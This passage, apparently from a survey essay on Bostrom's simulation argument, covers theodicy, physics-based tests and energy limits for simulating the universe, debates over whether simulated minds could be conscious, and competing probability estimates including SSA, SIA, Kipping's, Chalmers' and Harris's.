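It is hard to explain animal suffering by appeal to the Fall, because animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were humans to sin. Some defenders suggest that God foresaw human sin and added the suffering in advance. Crummett replies that a punishment falling largely on babies and animals is a strange way to do justice. He also sees no clear reason why human sin should affect the laws of nature. Simulators avoid the problems of timing and causation, because they would build the world before the suffering began, and building it would obviously cause the suffering. Crummett takes no position on whether the simulation solution is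 right overall.

All these solutions have to explain why God would allow a few creatures to do so much harm. Dainton argues that the laws of our world already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that most artificial worlds might be pleasant. But God could presumably let people build worlds while preventing the worst ones. One of Johnson's readers compared God to parents, who give children more freedom as the children show they can use it. Johnson is not persuaded that free will excuses God, and says only that theists who think it excuses God for allowing murder can say the same here.

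The solution also requires that the simulators did something wrong, because free will excuses God only for evils that come from its misuse. Crummett suggests that they may have been malicious or reckless, for instance by ignoring the chance that we would be conscious. Bostrom, however, doubts that creating a human race like ours is obviously immoral. If simulators are permitted to create such a world because its good outweighs its evil, a theist could defend God in the same way without simulators. The theist needs them only if creating our world was wrong, and must then believe that everyone in it exists because of a wrongful act.

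## Computing, physics and consciousness, 2012 to 2026

Simulators would need computers that could produce the world we observe, and the people they simulated would have to be conscious. In 2003 Bostrom made a rough estimate of the computing power needed and assumed that the simulated people would be conscious. Since 2012 several physicists have looked for evidence that the universe is simulated or argued that no computer could simulate it. Philosophers still disagree about whether a program can have experiences.

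### A grid behind space

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, started from simulations that physicists already run. To calculate how the strong nuclear force holds protons together, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, or lattice, and work out the fields at each point. The simulated regions are only a few times as wide as a proton. Doubling the width multiplies the computation required by about 32, and halving the distance between points multiplies it by about 64. Beane and colleagues still expected scientists with enough computing power to simulate cells and people one day.

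They then asked what we would notice if our universe ran on a cubic grid, using the crude methods of early lattice calculations. A grid cannot carry waves much shorter than the distance between its points. Shorter waves have more energy, so the spacing sets a maximum energy for every particle. The most energetic particles we observe are cosmic rays, which reach Earth from space and become very rare above about 10²⁰ electronvolts. A grid with a spacing of about 10⁻²⁷ metres would cut them off at that energy. A coarser grid would cut them off at a lower energy, so if there is a grid, it must be at least that fine.

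The cut-off alone is not evidence of a grid, because collisions with the faint radiation that fills space would also produce it. A cubic grid is different along its edges than along its diagonals, so if it caused the cut-off, the highest-energy cosmic rays would arrive unevenly, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. That pattern would be striking evidence of a grid, but its absence would mean little, because a finer grid would leave no visible pattern. The spacing could be a hundred million times smaller before reaching the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect their present theories of space to fail.

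Beane and colleagues concede that probably only the very earliest simulations would use such crude methods, since physicists already know how to remove most of the errors a grid causes. Bostrom adds that covering the whole observable universe with a uniform grid would waste an enormous amount of computing power. He expects simulators to generate plausible impressions for each person from a rough model of that person's surroundings. Beane and colleagues reason that we could in principle discover the simulators, because finite resources would force them to leave some gap between grid points, but this conclusion doesn't follow if they use no grid.

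A second experiment looked for errors in the simulators' hardware. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 test that measured how often stray radiation flips bits in computer memory. If the radiation came from base-level reality, moving the computer within our world would not change the rate. The rate fell sharply in a shielded underground bunker, so the radiation comes from our world. The test could only have detected simulators whose memory faults showed up as memory faults in our world, and a competent civilization would presumably correct its errors.

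### Quantum systems that resist simulation

Another approach is to look for something in nature that no computer could imitate, and quantum systems are the obvious candidates. A complete description of 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists often avoid this by random sampling, called quantum Monte Carlo. It breaks down when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, because the sampling error is then larger than the answer.

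In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin connected this breakdown to a physical property of certain systems related to the quantum Hall effect, which occurs in thin layers of electrons in a strong magnetic field. Some news outlets reported this as proof that we are not living in a simulation, but the result concerns one family of methods on ordinary computers, not every method. Bostrom points out that simulators could use quantum computers. They could also skip the calculation and invent laboratory readings that we could not tell from real ones.

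It is also unclear whether a grid can simulate all of known physics. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that theories that distinguish left from right, such as the accepted theory of particles, acquire an unwanted extra symmetry on a grid. Physicists have made progress with workarounds, such as simulating a space with an extra dimension whose boundary behaves like our world. Aaronson expects that a computer could in principle simulate even the final theory of physics.

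### The energy cost of a simulated Earth

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues from energy. Physics limits how much information a region can contain, and the limit grows with the region's radius R and the energy E inside it:

maximum information in bits = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Vazza, an astrophysicist in Bologna, multiplies this energy by the number of bits, taking T to be the temperature of empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

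| Simulated system | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (joules) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy the universe contains |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² | over 100,000 Suns turned entirely into energy |
| Earth, coarser | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | the Sun's output in two minutes |

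These amounts cover only the setup of the simulation, and each further time step needs about as much again. The first two cases are clearly infeasible for simulators with our physics. In the third, Vazza sets the level of detail by the most energetic neutrinos detected after passing through the Earth. He argues that a simulation coarser than a neutrino's wavelength would conflict with those observations.

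An advanced civilization could supply the energy of two minutes of sunlight, but the computation would take far too long. Light crosses the simulation's smallest detail in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so one simulated second needs more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza finds that even a black hole, which seems to be the fastest computer physics allows, would take 4 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds to simulate one second. That is about 1.3 million to 100 million years, though he prints the lower figure as 14 million. Simulated people would not notice the delay, but a single day of their lives would take the simulators more than 100 billion years.

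If the time step could be 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, each simulated second would take minutes or hours to compute. Vazza estimates that the computer would then need up to as much power as the brightest quasars emit.

His conclusion applies to simulators whose physics is like ours. He also drew a million imaginary universes at random, varying constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity over 20 powers of ten. In some of them a coarse simulation of Earth was feasible, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude, and he did not check whether they could support life. The simulation hypothesis could therefore be true even if his result is correct. The result would be a bigger problem for the simulation argument, which depends on a forecast of what civilizations like ours will do with our physics. If they cannot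 simulate anybody, the first two propositions may both be false without most people like us being simulated.

### How much simulators could leave out

Vazza's low-resolution simulation of the Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations for one second, more than 10⁴⁵ times Bostrom's highest estimate for all the thinking humans have ever done. Nearly all of these operations go to computing every part of the planet, including rock that nobody will ever see. Bostrom says that Vazza and other critics who assume such a comprehensive simulation miss the point.

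Edge and Brown (2026) made the same complaint in a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper. In an accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they cite research suggesting that people process only about 10 bits of information a second when they perceive and act. This is weak support, because the brain does far more computing than that rate reflects.

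Vazza accepts that his limits do not apply to a simulation of a single brain surrounded by hallucinations, but replies that many people who share a consistent world need a consistent model of it, and that once they do physics experiments the model quickly grows into his simulated Earth. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this growth without demonstrating it. Vazza also weakens his own case in a footnote by allowing that simulators could feed astronomers fake data with modest computing power. If they can fake the light of distant galaxies, it is hard to see why they could not fake the readings of a neutrino detector.

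According to Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder asks what algorithm could recognise conscious beings, work out what they are about to examine, and fill in the details without creating an inconsistency. Climate models show the difficulty. They cannot resolve anything smaller than some tens of kilometres, yet small-scale weather affects large-scale weather, and researchers get their approximations right only by checking them against observations.

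Simulators would have an easier task in one respect than climate scientists, whose forecasts have to match the weather that actually occurs. Simulated weather only has to be plausible, since the people inside have no other weather to compare it with. But nobody has estimated how much computing it would take to keep that weather consistent, so the true amount could lie anywhere in the enormous gap between Bostrom's estimate and Vazza's.

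Aaronson finds a related difficulty in the argument itself. A computer inside our universe can only simulate something smaller than our universe. If we are simulated, our simulators should therefore live in a larger universe and would not be our descendants. He grants that the argument avoids this difficulty if our universe is a low-resolution copy, but he thinks this removes the simplicity that made the argument attractive.

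### Undecidable truths

An argument from mathematical logic, if sound, would rule out a simulated universe however much computing power was available. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply this result to a future theory of quantum gravity in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue that if the theory consists of axioms and mechanical rules, it will miss some physical facts, perhaps including the exact microscopic states of black holes. They infer that a complete account of nature needs something no algorithm can supply. Since every simulation runs on algorithms, they conclude that the universe is not a simulation.

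In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that running a system does not require proving everything about it. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but a laptop can always compute the next step. A simulation of the universe would likewise only need to compute the next state. To rule out simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that some physical process depends on the answer to an undecidable question to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found such a process.

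Their examples do not fill this gap. One is that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum material, whether there is a minimum energy needed to excite it. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, notes that experiments cannot measure such undecidable properties. Aaronson had already argued that even uncomputable physics would not settle the matter, since a larger universe with its own uncomputable physics could simulate ours.

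Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a computer with enough memory could calculate anything we can measure. If this is true, no experiment can rule out that our observations are the output of a program. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can obtain and run a copy of its own code. Wolpert uses it to prove that a universe that obeys the thesis and contains a general-purpose computer could simulate itself. Its inhabitants would run a program that simulated them running that same program. The simulation would lag behind the original, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask which set of people is real.

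His proofs concern mathematical possibility and assume memory that can always grow, so they don't rule out Bostrom's suspicion that simulators would run short of computing power if we started running simulations. They do undermine the common claim that each simulated level must be weaker than the one running it. The work offers no experimental test, as the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) acknowledges.

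### What could count as evidence

Bostrom's reply to the physicists is that simulators could alter instruments, data files and memories. If so, no failed test counts for much against the simulation hypothesis. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson chooses to "blame it for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified".

Bostrom answers that some observations would clearly show that we are simulated. A window could pop up in front of you to announce it, or the simulators could bring you into their own world. Reports of "glitches" would not show it, he says, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we are simulated. He also argues that evidence about how likely civilizations are to survive and run simulations can bear on the hypothesis indirectly.

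This makes the hypothesis testable in Bayesian terms, but in a lopsided way. Suppose someone's credence that we are simulated is 0.20, and they think there was a 1 per cent chance that simulators would have revealed themselves by now. Since no window has appeared, their credence should fall to

(0.20 × 0.99) / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 0.198

A pop-up window announcing that we live in a simulation would raise the probability that we do almost to 1, while the absence of such a window hardly lowers it. Indirect evidence could raise or lower that probability, but it consists mostly of forecasts about the far future. Bostrom's reply that simulators could fake any measurement also strengthens Birch's objection, because they could have faked the physics on which Bostrom bases his estimates.

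An untestable claim may still be meaningful. Chalmers told Aaronson during a panel discussion that if we ran a simulation, we would find it perfectly meaningful to say that the people in it were simulated, even if they could never find out. Aaronson would call the question only "pre-meaningful" unless it affected what we should expect or do.

The philosopher Preston Greene argues that proving we live in a simulation could lead the simulators to shut it down. They might be running our world to learn how unsimulated civilizations develop, and once we had such proof, our history would no longer resemble an unsimulated one. A test would probably find nothing, however. Greene also describes a second risk, according to Turchin and colleagues. Suppose someone simulates her own past and resolves to end the simulation if its inhabitants start simulations of their own. She is probably in such a simulation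 too, so her own world may be ended for the same reason.

Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a test that would give clear evidence of whether we live in a simulation. He thinks philosophical arguments are safe, because unsimulated people would make the same arguments and reach the same conclusions.

Greene's warning assumes that simulators need us not to know we are simulated. They might instead want to see how people react to the discovery. Even if they do need our ignorance, they could hide the evidence or rerun the experiment, as Bostrom expects them to, and would then have no reason to end the simulation. The danger is real only if they also fail to keep us from knowing. Beane and colleagues' test can likewise work only if simulators are careless enough to leave such traces.

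### Could simulated people be conscious?

None of these disputes would matter if a program could not have experiences. In *Universe creation on a computer*, Gordon McCabe argues that a digital simulation of a thing is never an instance of that thing. The computer's parts undergo a series of physical changes, which represent a universe only because somebody interprets them that way. He concludes that nobody can live in a simulation. Moravec had also noticed that almost anything can be interpreted as a simulation, but he concluded that simulated worlds are everywhere.

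The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, observing that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He held that brains cause consciousness through their biology, and that a program copies only the form of the process. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed a more detailed view of this kind, which links experience to the way living bodies regulate themselves to stay alive. He argues that brains, unlike computers, have no clean division between the program and the machine that runs it. If Seth is right, copying the pattern of signals between neurons leaves out something consciousness depends on.

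The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness does not require life but depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The circuits in an ordinary computer interact very little at any moment, whatever program it runs. According to the theory, the computer could therefore simulate a human brain perfectly and experience almost nothing. The theory remains controversial, but it shows that someone can deny that running a program can produce consciousness without believing that neurons have any special power.

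Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. They think that having a mind is more like adding, which a simulated calculator really does, than like being wet, which a simulated storm is not. They can also answer McCabe that not every interpretation counts, because a computer runs a program only if its states would have changed in the right way had the inputs been different, and whether they would have does not depend on an observer.

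Chalmers gives the best-known argument for this side. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. Your muscles receive the same commands, so you keep saying that you see the sky as vividly as ever. If the chips cannot support experience, either your experience disappears suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced, or it fades while you sincerely report that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that you would remain fully conscious.

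Opponents of the neuron-replacement argument can say that no chip could do everything a living neuron does, or accept that your reports would continue while your experience faded. The argument supports artificial brains more directly than software, because the chips are connected in the same way as the neurons they replace. Functionalists extend it to software by moving the chips' work, piece by piece, into a single processor. A supporter of integrated information theory will say that experience disappears at this step. Neither side has an experiment to settle the matter, because both predict the same behaviour.

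If no computer can be conscious, none of us is a computer program, and all three of Bostrom's propositions could be false. Anyone who doubts that computers can be conscious should therefore lower their credence in the simulation hypothesis in proportion. For example, someone who would put the chance that we are simulated at one third if computers can be conscious, but gives that condition a credence of one half, should put the chance at about one sixth.

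The result is different if consciousness merely needs special hardware, because simulators could build machines with the physical structure of brains. If these took a million times the resources to run, Bostrom's planet-sized computer, using a millionth of its power, would finish about two histories a year instead of two million. Over a long enough period, simulated people could still be the majority. If consciousness needs living tissue, simulators would have to use the biological brains or built environments that Dainton describes, and Bostrom's figures would no longer apply.

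Simulators might also be able to create consciousness but choose not to use the computing power it would take. Turchin and colleagues consider the possibility that most simulations contain only unconscious people, in which case being conscious is evidence of living in base-level reality. Bostrom suggests that some simulations might include a few important people in full detail and fill the background with unconscious extras. Famous people would then have an additional reason to suspect that they are simulated, though he calls this kind of reasoning murky. Everyone else would have a small reason to think they are not in one of those simulations.

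## How likely is it? Probability estimates from 2014 to 2026

Schwitzgebel puts the chance that we are simulated at 0.1 to 1 per cent, Chalmers at 25 per cent or more, and Thomas thinks we are much more likely to be simulated than not. All three know the same facts about computers and brains, but they differ partly because Bostrom left some questions open in his 2003 paper. He gave little reason for spreading credence evenly over his three propositions, and he did not ask whether we are more likely to be in a world with more people.

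### Two possibilities or three

Elon Musk has said that the chance that we live in base-level reality is one in billions. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, objects in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) that people reach such figures by counting simulated and unsimulated realities, and so assume that simulations exist. He also gives weight to the possibility that they do not.

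He merges Bostrom's first two propositions, because they have the same result. Whether civilizations die out or lose interest, nobody simulates conscious people. The rival hypothesis is that posthuman civilizations do run such simulations. Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly in base-level reality. If there are N simulated realities, only one reality in N + 1 is the base level. Therefore

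probability of base-level reality = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(N + 1)

With one simulated reality, the probability that we are not simulated is 0.75. With 999, it is 0.5005, so the probability that we are simulated is 0.4995. That probability stays below one half however large N, the number of simulated realities, becomes.

An even split over Bostrom's three propositions gives about one third instead. The difference arises because Kipping merges two of the propositions and resets their combined share to one half. Someone who keeps one third for each proposition has two thirds for the merged pair, and averaging in Kipping's way still gives just under one third. A third person might ask first whether civilizations survive, and then whether the survivors run simulations. Even odds on both questions would give one quarter. All three people start from the same ignorance and divide the probability evenly,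 and their answers differ for the same reason as the two answers about the cube factory in Bertrand's paradox.

Kipping goes further and calls one half the highest probability anyone can assign to the simulation hypothesis. That limit holds only with his prior. Someone with good evidence that civilizations survive and like running simulations could give the second hypothesis a prior of 0.9, and the same calculation would then yield almost 0.9. Kipping thinks any correction should go the other way, because a world full of nested simulations is much more complex than one without them. But it is unclear how large the penalty for complexity should be, because simulations need no new laws of nature, only civilizations that use the computers their physics allows.

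### Chalmers' barriers

Estimating the obstacles to simulation one at a time is less arbitrary than dividing credence evenly. Chalmers calls these obstacles "sim blockers", and in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* he lists six:

- Unsimulated civilizations die before they can create simulated people.
- They choose not to create any.
- Intelligent simulated people are impossible.
- Conscious simulated people are impossible.
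- Simulated people would take too much computing power.
- Simulators avoid creating people who are conscious.

Bostrom includes only the first two barriers in his propositions. He removes the fourth and fifth by assuming that computers can be conscious and that there will be enough computing power, but Chalmers notes that removing the remaining two would take further assumptions. Chalmers finds this division fairly arbitrary, since it is no more certain that computers can be conscious than that civilizations survive. He prefers to say that either we are simulated, or people like us cannot be simulated, or they can be but few civilizations will create them.

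Chalmers argues for a substantial credence because none of the barriers looks probable enough to rule simulation out. As Avnur (2022) summarises the reasoning in a review of *Reality+*, there will probably be many advanced civilizations able to run trillions of detailed simulations, and some will be enough like us to want to. Even if only one in a million did so, simulated people could vastly outnumber everyone else. Chalmers therefore puts the chance that we are simulated at 25 per cent or more. Even odds that people like us can be simulated, combined with even odds that civilizations would then create many of them, also give 25 per cent.

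The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the hypothesis does not deserve to be taken seriously. He suspects that consciousness depends on the biology of neurons, and he sees no clear reason why anyone would run so many simulations. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) answers the second point by noting that people already run simulations for purposes such as science, engineering and prediction. Scientists who could easily simulate whole universes with different laws would learn what kinds of universe are possible. Chalmers then argues that even Godfrey-Smith should give some credence to the opposite view on each point. If he allows a 10 per cent chance that conscious people like us can be simulated, and a 10 per cent chance that civilizations would create many of them, multiplying gives 1 per cent, which Chalmers considers ample reason to take the hypothesis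 seriously.

The multiplication is valid only if the two claims are independent, as Chalmers says, but they may not be. If simulated people can suffer, a decent civilization has a moral reason not to create them, so the first claim makes the second less likely and the product could be well under 1 per cent. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, still disputes the first number, arguing that the reasons given for substrate independence are not good. He adds that his objection applies to people who are wholly simulated, not to biological beings in a situation like that of *The Matrix*. Chalmers' figure of 25 per cent and Schwitzgebel's of 1 per cent or less are thus mostly judgments about consciousness and motives, and neither is based on observed frequencies or experiments.

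### Belonging to the majority

Chalmers assumes that if most people like us are simulated, we probably are too. Anyone who accepts this must either doubt that most people like us are simulated or accept that they are probably simulated themselves. Weatherson resisted this in 2003 by criticising the bland indifference principle, and two later writers reject it for different reasons.

In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017, first drafted in 2014), Leuenberger argues that minds of different kinds should not count equally. The method starts with a simple computer running a program whose bits are chosen by coin toss. Any particular 100-bit program has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so outputs that need only a short program are much more likely than outputs that need a long one. Leuenberger applies this to states of mind. The shortest program that would output the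 present state of your brain probably has two parts. The first runs the laws of physics to generate the entire history of the universe, and the second finds your mind in that history and outputs it.

Simulated and unsimulated people in the same universe share the first part, since the simulators' computer is a physical object in that universe. The second part may be longer for one group than for the other, because reading a mind out of a brain is a different task from reading it out of a processor. Each extra bit halves a mind's weight. If there are S simulated and R unsimulated minds, with average weights s and r, then

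probability of being simulated = S × s / (S × s + R × r)

Suppose there are a million simulated minds for each unsimulated one. If reading out a simulated mind takes 20 more bits than reading out an unsimulated one, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and the probability of being simulated is 0.49. If it takes 30 more bits, the probability is about 0.001. If it takes fewer bits than reading out an unsimulated mind, the probability is higher than a simple count would suggest.

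Leuenberger concludes that Bostrom's three propositions are a false trilemma. This is an overstatement, because in the 2003 formula the third proposition concerns the share of people who are simulated, and weighting does not change that share. It only means that your credence need not match it. Bostrom's argument from betting is a good reply. In the 30-bit example, people who followed Leuenberger's weights would bet that they were not simulated, and a million of them would lose for each one who won. The weights also depend on which simple computer one starts from, and Leuenberger admits that nobody can yet calculate them. Özkural had used related ideas to put the probability of the simulation hypothesis at 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰, which Leuenberger rejects as completely incorrect.

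Schwarz also denies that every mind with your experiences should get an equal share of your credence, but his reason is that some scenarios deserve almost none from the start. All our evidence so far is consistent with everything turning into plum jam tomorrow. There are at least as many possible worlds where this happens as ordinary ones, yet a reasonable person ignores them. Schwarz thinks a hidden layer of reality beneath our own belongs in the same category. He adds that most programs that generated experiences would probably generate poor and chaotic ones, so the richness of ours is some evidence against simulation.

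Schwarz supports his view with a parallel case. Some physical theories predict enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations and briefly have experiences like ours. If such a theory is true and you are equally likely to be any being with your experiences, you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But the physics behind the theory also includes the fact that we live on a planet, which a Boltzmann brain does not. So you have to give up either the physics or the assumption of equal likelihood. Schwarz gives up the assumption, and he thinks the simulation argument fails at the same step.

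Chalmers denies that the simulation and Boltzmann brain cases are parallel. Someone who believed they were a Boltzmann brain would have to reject nearly everything they had learned, including the physics that led them to the belief. In a simulation, he holds, trees and tables would still exist as digital processes, and most of our beliefs would be true. Schwarz is not convinced, but he allows that Chalmers might be right about trees. Even then, he says, we would be wrong to believe that nothing lies beneath them, and he gives little credence to scenarios in which our methods for reaching such conclusions fail.

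Schwarz admits that his argument begs the question against someone who already believes we are simulated, and he sees no need to argue on a sceptic's terms. A low prior is reasonable for a hidden layer that nobody has reason to expect, but it is less secure against positive evidence. Most people rightly assume that they are not hallucinating, but they should change their minds if they learn that half the population has taken Chalmers' imaginary drug. If we ever had equally good evidence that most people like us were simulated, Schwarz's general distrust of hidden layers would not justify ignoring it.

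### Worlds with more people

We do not know whether simulated people exist, but worlds containing them would usually have far more people than worlds without them. Philosophers who study self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is) disagree about whether this makes the more populous worlds more likely to be ours. There are two main rules for deciding this.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers of your kind who actually exist. The doomsday argument relies on a rule of this sort. Bostrom defends such a rule in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* and says that the bland indifference principle follows from it as a trivial special case. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for worlds with many observers. You multiply each world's prior probability by the number of observers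 like you in it, then scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. The first contains one unsimulated population. The second contains the same population and 999 simulated ones of the same size.

| Rule | Credence in the first world | Credence in the second world | Credence that you are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 999/1,000 ≈ 0.50 |
| SIA | (0.5 × 1) / 500.5 ≈ 0.001 | (0.5 × 1,000) / 500.5 ≈ 0.999 | 0.999 × 999/1,000 ≈ 0.998 |

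The divisor in the second row is the sum of the two weighted priors, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000. Both rules satisfy the bland indifference principle, since under either one a person who knew they were in the second world would have a credence of 0.999 in being simulated. The rules give different probabilities for which world you are in, and Bostrom's paper doesn't answer which world is more likely.

Kipping's result agrees with SSA. He takes the probability of finding ourselves in some reality to be 1 whether or not simulations exist, so the extra realities don't make it more likely that simulations exist. A supporter of SIA would reject this step and would also think we are almost certainly simulated.

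The usual objection to SIA is Bostrom's thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the two remaining theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely, but hardly anyone thinks they should cancel the experiment.

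SSA also has odd results. Chalmers describes an argument that ants are probably not conscious. If they were, almost all conscious beings would be ants or simpler creatures, and a random conscious being would almost certainly not be human, yet we are human. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in a similar way against the idea that we live in a simulation. If simulations nest inside one another, most observers live in simulations with too few resources to run others, and we do not seem to live in one of those. Chalmers answers that the simulation argument counts only people with experiences like ours, and does not require us to be typical of conscious beings in general. This protects the argument from Carroll's objection, but SSA's result then depends on which beings one chooses to count.

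Suppose a reliable source tells you that you are not simulated. Under SIA, the two worlds in the table become equally likely, but under SSA, your credence in the world with 999 simulated populations falls from 0.5 to 0.001. The second oddity is that, under SSA, you would have to be nearly certain that your descendants will not run simulations, even if they had already bought the computers to do it.

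### Thomas's expected number

The choice between these two rules also affects what follows from Thomas's theorem. According to the theorem, the odds that I am simulated are at least the expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person, supposing that I am not simulated. The reasoning is ordinary statistics. If one smoker in 15 develops lung cancer, a smoker with no other relevant information should put their own chance at one in 15. Similarly, Thomas starts from the proportion of simulated people among those who live in worlds like ours, and argues that we know little else that bears on whether we are simulated.

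In the two-world case the theorem holds under either rule. Under SSA, someone who supposes that they are not simulated has a credence of 0.001 in the world with 999 simulated populations. The expected number of simulated populations is then 999 × 0.001, or about 1, so the odds of being simulated are even. Under SIA, the credence is 0.5 and the expected number is 499.5, so the odds are 499.5 to 1. Thomas's near-certainty therefore requires that the forecast of many simulations stay reasonably probable on the supposition that we are not simulated. He justifies this with Bostrom's estimates of computing power rather than with SIA. Those estimates suggest that our descendants could run enormous numbers of simulations with a negligible share of their resources, even on a whim.

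A critic can accept the theorem and change the forecast. Suppose you had never doubted that you were unsimulated, and had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that humanity would create a million simulated populations. The indifference principle commits you to thinking that, in such a world, you are a million times more likely to be simulated than not. You could keep the 1 per cent and become almost certain that you are simulated, or you could conclude that if you are not simulated, the chance of such a future is far below 1 per cent. The theorem does not favour either response. Thomas can say that the 1 per cent reflects what we know about engineering and human motives, and that a puzzle about who we are is no evidence about either.

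But if we keep the forecast, evidence about the future also hardly affects the conclusion that we are simulated. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid on its way to Earth, and the chance of humanity surviving to run simulations fell to one in a billion. If the survivors might create 10¹⁵ simulated populations, the expected number would still be a million, and we would still have to be almost certain that we were simulated. The conclusion depends mainly on how large a number the forecaster is willing to imagine, which is a good reason to doubt that ordinary forecasts can supply the number Thomas needs.

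Thomas considers a different objection the most interesting. We seem to know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old, vast and mostly lifeless. Simulators would need fewer resources to create a small inhabited region and make it look as if it had such surroundings. If Thomas counts only people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, few of them will be simulated. If he counts everybody, our knowledge of the universe is extra evidence that we are not simulated. One solution is that our evidence includes only how the universe appears, which would be the same whether or not we are simulated. Thomas prefers to treat evidence as what we know, and argues that when appearances strongly suggest we are simulated, we may no longer know that the universe is as it looks. He admits that he lacks a compelling argument for this.

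### The fear of being switched off

Other estimates depend on what posthuman civilizations would want. Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* (2023) that they would have a strong selfish reason not to simulate conscious people, which makes Bostrom's second proposition likely and removes much of the support for the third.

Harris first supposes that civilizations in base-level reality run many simulations. Civilizations inside those simulations would presumably run many too, so the number of simulated people would grow at each level, and a simulated person should not expect to be near the base. But every level depends on the computers in base-level reality, and if those are finite, the series must stop somewhere. A civilization that starts a simulation might overload a computer on which its own existence depends, or its simulators might shut it down to protect themselves.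 A civilization in base-level reality faces neither danger, but it cannot know that it is there. Harris builds on Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), which argued that running ancestor-simulations is risky for those who run them.

Harris argues that any one civilization has reason to fear that its own simulation could cause the collapse. The people in it may go on to create simulations, and those may contain others, so the danger grows even if the first simulation is safe. Discovering more efficient computers would not remove the fear, because a simulated civilization learns only about the resources of its simulated world. Human carelessness about nuclear weapons and climate change does not show that posthumans would ignore the risk. Harris attributes much of that carelessness to ignorance and the difficulty of acting together, whereas each civilization can protect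 itself by not running simulations, whatever the others do.

Bostrom replies that a tiny number of exceptions would be enough. If one civilization in ten matures, one mature civilization in 100,000 is willing to run simulations, and each of those runs two million, about two thirds of all people would be simulated. Harris's argument therefore works only if the fear is close to universal.

The fear also weakens itself. If it stops nearly everyone from running simulations, hardly anyone is simulated, and a civilization that works this out has little to fear. It might then run simulations, as would others that reasoned the same way, and the danger would return. Harris reports that Greene found the same instability in the decision whether to create simulated people. Such reasoning seems unlikely to lead almost every civilization to the same choice.

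Simulators could also avoid most of the danger of nesting by ending or restarting each simulation before its inhabitants could run their own. Such simulations would be full of people at about our stage of history. Harris's argument makes the second proposition somewhat more likely, but it does not justify much confidence that simulations are rare.

### How progress would change the odds

Bostrom holds that coming close to technological maturity with no danger in sight would lower the probability of the first proposition and raise that of the other two. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone gives each proposition a probability of one third, treats them as exclusive, and puts our chance of getting that far safely at 0.05 if almost all civilizations perish before maturity and 0.5 otherwise. The first proposition would then fall to about 5 per cent, and the other two would rise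 to about 48 per cent each.

This assumes that simulated civilizations would be as likely as unsimulated ones to come close to maturity. In 2003 Bostrom suspected that simulators might end simulations around then to save computing power. If that halved the chance of getting that far under the third proposition, to 0.25, the credences in the three propositions would be about 6, 63 and 31 per cent. Progress would then have raised the credence in only the second proposition, and the simulation hypothesis would be slightly less likely than before.

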